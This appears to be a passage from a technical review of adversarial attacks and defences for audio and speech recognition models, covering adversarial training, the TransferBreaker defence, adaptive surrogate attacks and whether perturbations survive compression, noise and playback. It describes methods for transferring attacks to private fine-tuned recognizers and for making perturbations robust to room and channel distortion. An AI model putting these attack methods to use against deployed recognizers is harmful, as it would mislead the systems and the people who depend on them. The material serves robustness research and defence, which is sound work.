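Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The fragile-feature account predicts this, since a model trained not to rely on a faint hum to recognize buses loses a useful clue. For ImageNet, Nafez and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 88% for the best ordinary models and 77% for the best adversarially trained one, whose accuracy falls to 58% under attack. In their own speech experiments, adversarial training raised the average word error rate on clean speech from 16.4% to 20.3%.

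Adversarial training can stop lowering performance on clean recordings when the test recordings differ from the training recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of network on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on long field recordings, where several species often call at once. Adversarial training improved average precision on clean field recordings by up to 10.5% (relative). The perturbations apparently worked as data augmentation, training the models to ignore differences in microphones and surroundings.

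It also made the models harder to attack. At ε = 0.01, one network's score for how much performance it kept under attack rose from 0.74 to 0.89. Heinrich and colleagues computed these attacks with full access to the defended models. However, they altered the spectrograms directly, and some of the altered spectrograms may not correspond to any real sound.

Speech recognition shows a similar benefit. Nafez and colleagues compressed clean Polish speech with a low-bitrate telephone codec and compared three recognizers fine-tuned in the ordinary way with versions trained using their defence, a form of adversarial training. The defended versions made more errors on the original recordings but fewer on the compressed ones. For wav2vec 2.0, the error rate on compressed speech was 25.1% with the defence and 29.1% without it.

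An older alternative was to use a less sensitive kind of classifier. In 2019, Esmaeilpour and colleagues smoothed wavelet pictures of everyday sounds and classified them with a support vector machine. It reached 86% accuracy on the UrbanSound8K collection, against 90% for the convolutional network AlexNet. The support vector machine still mislabelled 42% to 60% of the clips under attacks made for convolutional networks, and 59% to 62% under an attack designed for support vector machines. The classifier mislabelled about 14% of the clips without any attack, so the attacks did not cause all of these errors.

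### Fine-tuned copies of a public model

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez et al., 2026) is the most detailed recent evaluation of a defence against transfer in audio. It studies the private copies that organizations make by fine-tuning public speech recognizers. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of speech in each of three languages. Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3-turbo take log-mel spectrograms as input, while wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B take raw audio. They used untargeted attacks and fed them directly to the recognizer as digital audio.

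Fine-tuning on more data hardly helps. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. The word error rate under attack was only four or five percentage points lower than after 30 hours, and stayed around 82%.

The kind of error depends on the recognizer. Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already produced, so a corrupted input can make it repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. It transcribed one Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit thanking people for watching. Wav2vec 2.0 and MMS predict text frame by frame, and their errors were mostly wrong, missing or broken words.

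### How TransferBreaker changes the copy

TransferBreaker focuses on protecting the private copy against perturbations that work on the public model, whereas standard adversarial training tries to protect it against every permitted perturbation. For each training recording, TransferBreaker computes a perturbation δ on a frozen version of the public model and trains the private copy to transcribe the perturbed recording correctly.

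A toy example with two audio samples shows the difference. Suppose the slopes of the copy's loss are 3 and 4, and the public model's attack raises both samples by ε, which increases the loss by 7ε. Standard training might shrink both slopes to 1, so no attack within the limit can add more than 2ε. Training against the public model's attack alone could leave slopes of 4 and −4. That attack then adds nothing, but an attacker who raises the first sample by ε and lowers the second by ε adds 8ε.

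To reduce this weakness, TransferBreaker uses an ensemble attack for defence, computing half of its training perturbations on the public model and the private copy together. Over ten steps, the copy's share of the combined gradient rises from 5% to 50%, so each perturbation starts from the public model's weaknesses and moves toward those the copy shares.

The full training loss is

L(f_t(x), y) + 4 · L(f_t(x + δ), y) + 2.5 · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖² / m

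where f_t is the private copy, h_t(x + δ) is its encoder's output for the attacked recording, and h_b(x) is the public model's encoder output for the clean recording. Each output contains m numbers. The last term means the defence doesn't separate the two models by making them represent speech differently. It pulls the copy's view of attacked speech toward the public model's view of clean speech, so the models stay similar on ordinary recordings and differ in how they react to the perturbation. Leaving this term out raised the word error rate under attack by three points on average, across three of the four models.

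The table gives average word error rates over the four recognizers, on clean speech and on speech attacked through the public model.

| Language | Ordinary fine-tuning, clean | Ordinary fine-tuning, attacked | Standard adversarial training, clean | Standard adversarial training, attacked | TransferBreaker, clean | TransferBreaker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 10% | 81% | 13% | 35% | 13% | 22% |
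| Portuguese | 15% | 92% | 18% | 41% | 17% | 24% |
| Arabic | 24% | 105% | 29% | 53% | 27% | 38% |

The defence worsens results on clean speech by 2.5 points, averaged over the three languages. The public models averaged 24.5% without any fine-tuning, so an organization that uses TransferBreaker keeps about 70% of the accuracy it gained by fine-tuning. The defence also slows training. For Whisper-medium, each pass through the training data took 5.2 hours instead of 25 minutes.

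These figures come from an attacker who used the original public model and did not adapt. In each of six tests on Polish and Portuguese, at least one of seven alternative attacks raised the error rate by 1.4 to 3.6 points more than the attack used here.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker can apply TransferBreaker to the same public model and use the result as a surrogate. Nafez and colleagues trained such surrogates on audiobooks, while the private copies were trained on recordings of volunteers reading prompts aloud. They also tested an attacker who has the private training data and one who has the private copy itself. The table averages the results for Whisper-medium and wav2vec 2.0 on Polish and Portuguese, all with TransferBreaker.

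| What the attacker has | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| no attack | 17% |
| the public model | 26% |
| the public model and the defence method | 45% |
| the public model, the defence method and the private training data | 49% |
| the private copy | 58% |

Knowing the method therefore helps the attacker far more than also having the data. But all of these attacks cause fewer errors than the public model's perturbations caused in the undefended copies, which had an average error rate of 92% in the same four tests.

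Adaptation also removes most of TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial training. In six tests on the two languages, error rates under attacks from the public model were 24.0% with TransferBreaker and 37.6% with standard adversarial training. Under the surrogate attack, they were 43.1% and 45.0%. The two defences performed equally under direct attacks with full access. The paper gives no error bars, so the 1.9-point gap under the surrogate attack may not be meaningful.

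Training only on the public model's perturbations, without the mixed ones, was slightly better against the public model, at 23.0%, but reached 56.7% against the adaptive surrogate. The toy example has the same weakness, because the copy learns to resist one set of directions but stays sensitive to others.

### Six checkpoints as surrogates

Nafez and colleagues also gave the adaptive attacker an ensemble of six checkpoints saved from the training of one surrogate. Attacking all six at once with CWA took about twelve times the computation of the single-surrogate attack, but on Polish it raised the word error rate against TransferBreaker by only 1.9 to 2.3 points.

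| Recognizer | One surrogate | Six checkpoints | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 44.1% | 46.4% | 57.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 40.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| MMS-1B | 37.2% | 39.1% | not reported |

On the two recognizers with a full-access result, the ensemble closed only about a sixth of the gap between using one surrogate and having full access. That gain may not come from having more models, because CWA also searches for flat regions of the loss.

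The checkpoints are near copies. They share a public model, an architecture, an input representation and a training set, and were fine-tuned with a low learning rate, so their gradients were probably very similar. By the earlier arithmetic, six surrogates whose gradients have an average pairwise cosine of 0.8 are only about 10% better aligned with the target than one of them alone. The small gain is therefore roughly what we would expect, and it can't show that TransferBreaker resists ensembles in general.

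A test with independent models would combine surrogates built from different public recognizers, such as Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS. It isn't clear how much these would help here, because the single surrogate already shares the target's starting weights, and adding unrelated models might make the perturbation exploit less of what the surrogate and target have in common. An independent ensemble should help more when the attacker doesn't know which public model the organization used.

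In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue that testers of image models can't cover every possible surrogate and should include at least one that resembles the target and one that doesn't. They propose measuring resemblance by centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks' internal activations group the same inputs. They report no experiments. The TransferBreaker evaluation lacks the dissimilar surrogate they recommend, since every surrogate in it descends from the target's own public model.

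### Compression, resampling, noise and reverberation

Audio is often compressed or picks up room noise before it reaches a classifier. In *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler (2019) tested how well adversarial sounds withstand such changes. They altered the examples from their earlier study of five sound classifiers and gave each one back to the model it was made for. To add reverberation, they combined the recording with the measured echo of a large hall.

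The table averages over the five models and four attacks. The first three columns give shares of the adversarial examples, and the last gives the share of clean clips that the same treatment caused a model to mislabel.

| Treatment | Still had the attack's label | Correct label returned | Got another wrong label | Clean clips mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 128 kbps | 84% | 16% | 1% | 0.1% |
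| MP3 at 48 kbps | 45% | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| resampling to 16 kHz and back | 42% | 48% | 10% | 14% |
| white noise at 40 dB | 32% | 64% | 5% | 2% |
| white noise at 20 dB | 3% | 74% | 23% | 13% |
| reverberation | 4% | 67% | 29% | 17% |

White noise at 40 dB is the least harmful effective treatment. It restored the correct label to almost two thirds of the adversarial examples and caused errors on only 2% of clean clips. Noise at 20 dB and reverberation removed nearly all of the attack's labels. But an untargeted attacker succeeds with any wrong label, and 33% of the adversarial clips still had one after reverberation. Reverberation itself may be responsible for many of these errors, since it also caused errors on 17% of clean clips.

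The attacker did not adapt to any of the treatments, and the perturbations were very quiet, with an average SNR of 50 to 56 dB depending on the attack. Noise at 40 dB therefore had about three to six times their amplitude. The same team's later targeted perturbations on VGG13 averaged 29 dB, which is louder than that noise. Most of the attacks with high transfer rates are louder still, so the survival rates in the table probably don't apply to them.

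The model's confidence in the wrong label only loosely predicted whether that label would survive added noise. DeepFool's examples had an average confidence of 35%, and 16% of their labels remained after noise at 40 dB. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack had a confidence of 71% and the highest share of labels remaining, 44%. The two targeted attacks had confidences of 97% and 98%, but only 36% and 32% of their labels remained.

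Reducing the sampling rate from 32 to 20 kHz, which removes sound above 10 kHz, restored the correct label to about 97% of the examples made on dense-wav but only 72% of those made on dense-mel. The waveform model's perturbations evidently depended on high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the mel scale gives high frequencies less weight, which would also help explain why perturbations made on waveform models transfer poorly to spectrogram models.

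Removing the perturbation with a denoiser worked less well in speech recognition. Nafez and colleagues put the denoiser CleanUNet in front of an ordinarily fine-tuned Whisper-medium model, and the word error rate under attack fell from 87% to 64% in Polish and from 84% to 63% in Portuguese. A diffusion model, which adds noise to the recording and then reconstructs clean speech, lowered the rates further, to 52% and 54%, but more than doubled the error rate on clean recordings. The attacker didn't know about either defence. An attacker who computed gradients through the denoiser would probably do better.

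### Surviving the channel and transferring

A perturbation survives a channel, such as a codec or a room, if it still fools the surrogate after the sound has passed through. Transfer instead means fooling a held-out target that receives the perturbation intact. Subramanian and colleagues measured only survival, while nearly all the transfer rates from other studies are for targets that receive the exact waveform the attacker computed.

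An attacker who plays a sound through a loudspeaker near an unknown device needs a perturbation that both survives playback and transfers to the device's model. The two rates can't be multiplied to find how often this happens unless the outcomes are unrelated. Suppose 40% of perturbations transfer and 30% survive. If the outcomes are unrelated, 12% do both, but if every perturbation that survives also transfers, 30% do. The outcomes are probably related, because a louder perturbation that goes further past the surrogate's boundary should have a better chance of each.

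Adaptive attackers can also prepare for the channel. Subramanian and colleagues point to attacks on speech recognizers by Yakura and Sakuma and by Qin and colleagues, which simulated real-world distortion while computing the perturbation. One way to do this is to maximize the average loss over many random distortions C:

maximize over δ: the average of L(f(C(x + δ)), y)

Averaging one surrogate's loss over different channels has the same form as an ensemble attack on averaged losses. It favours perturbations that withstand distortion, but because every member has the same weights, the attack can't exploit features that the surrogate never learned.

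Nafez and colleagues tried something similar against TransferBreaker. At each step, they applied a random change to the recording, such as a time shift, a slight pitch change, a filter or faint noise. This raised the word error rate by only 1.4 to 3.2 points compared with the same attack without these changes. They made the perturbations on the public model and delivered them without distortion, so the increase reflects only the benefit to transfer. The random changes might help considerably more if the sound had to cross a room first.
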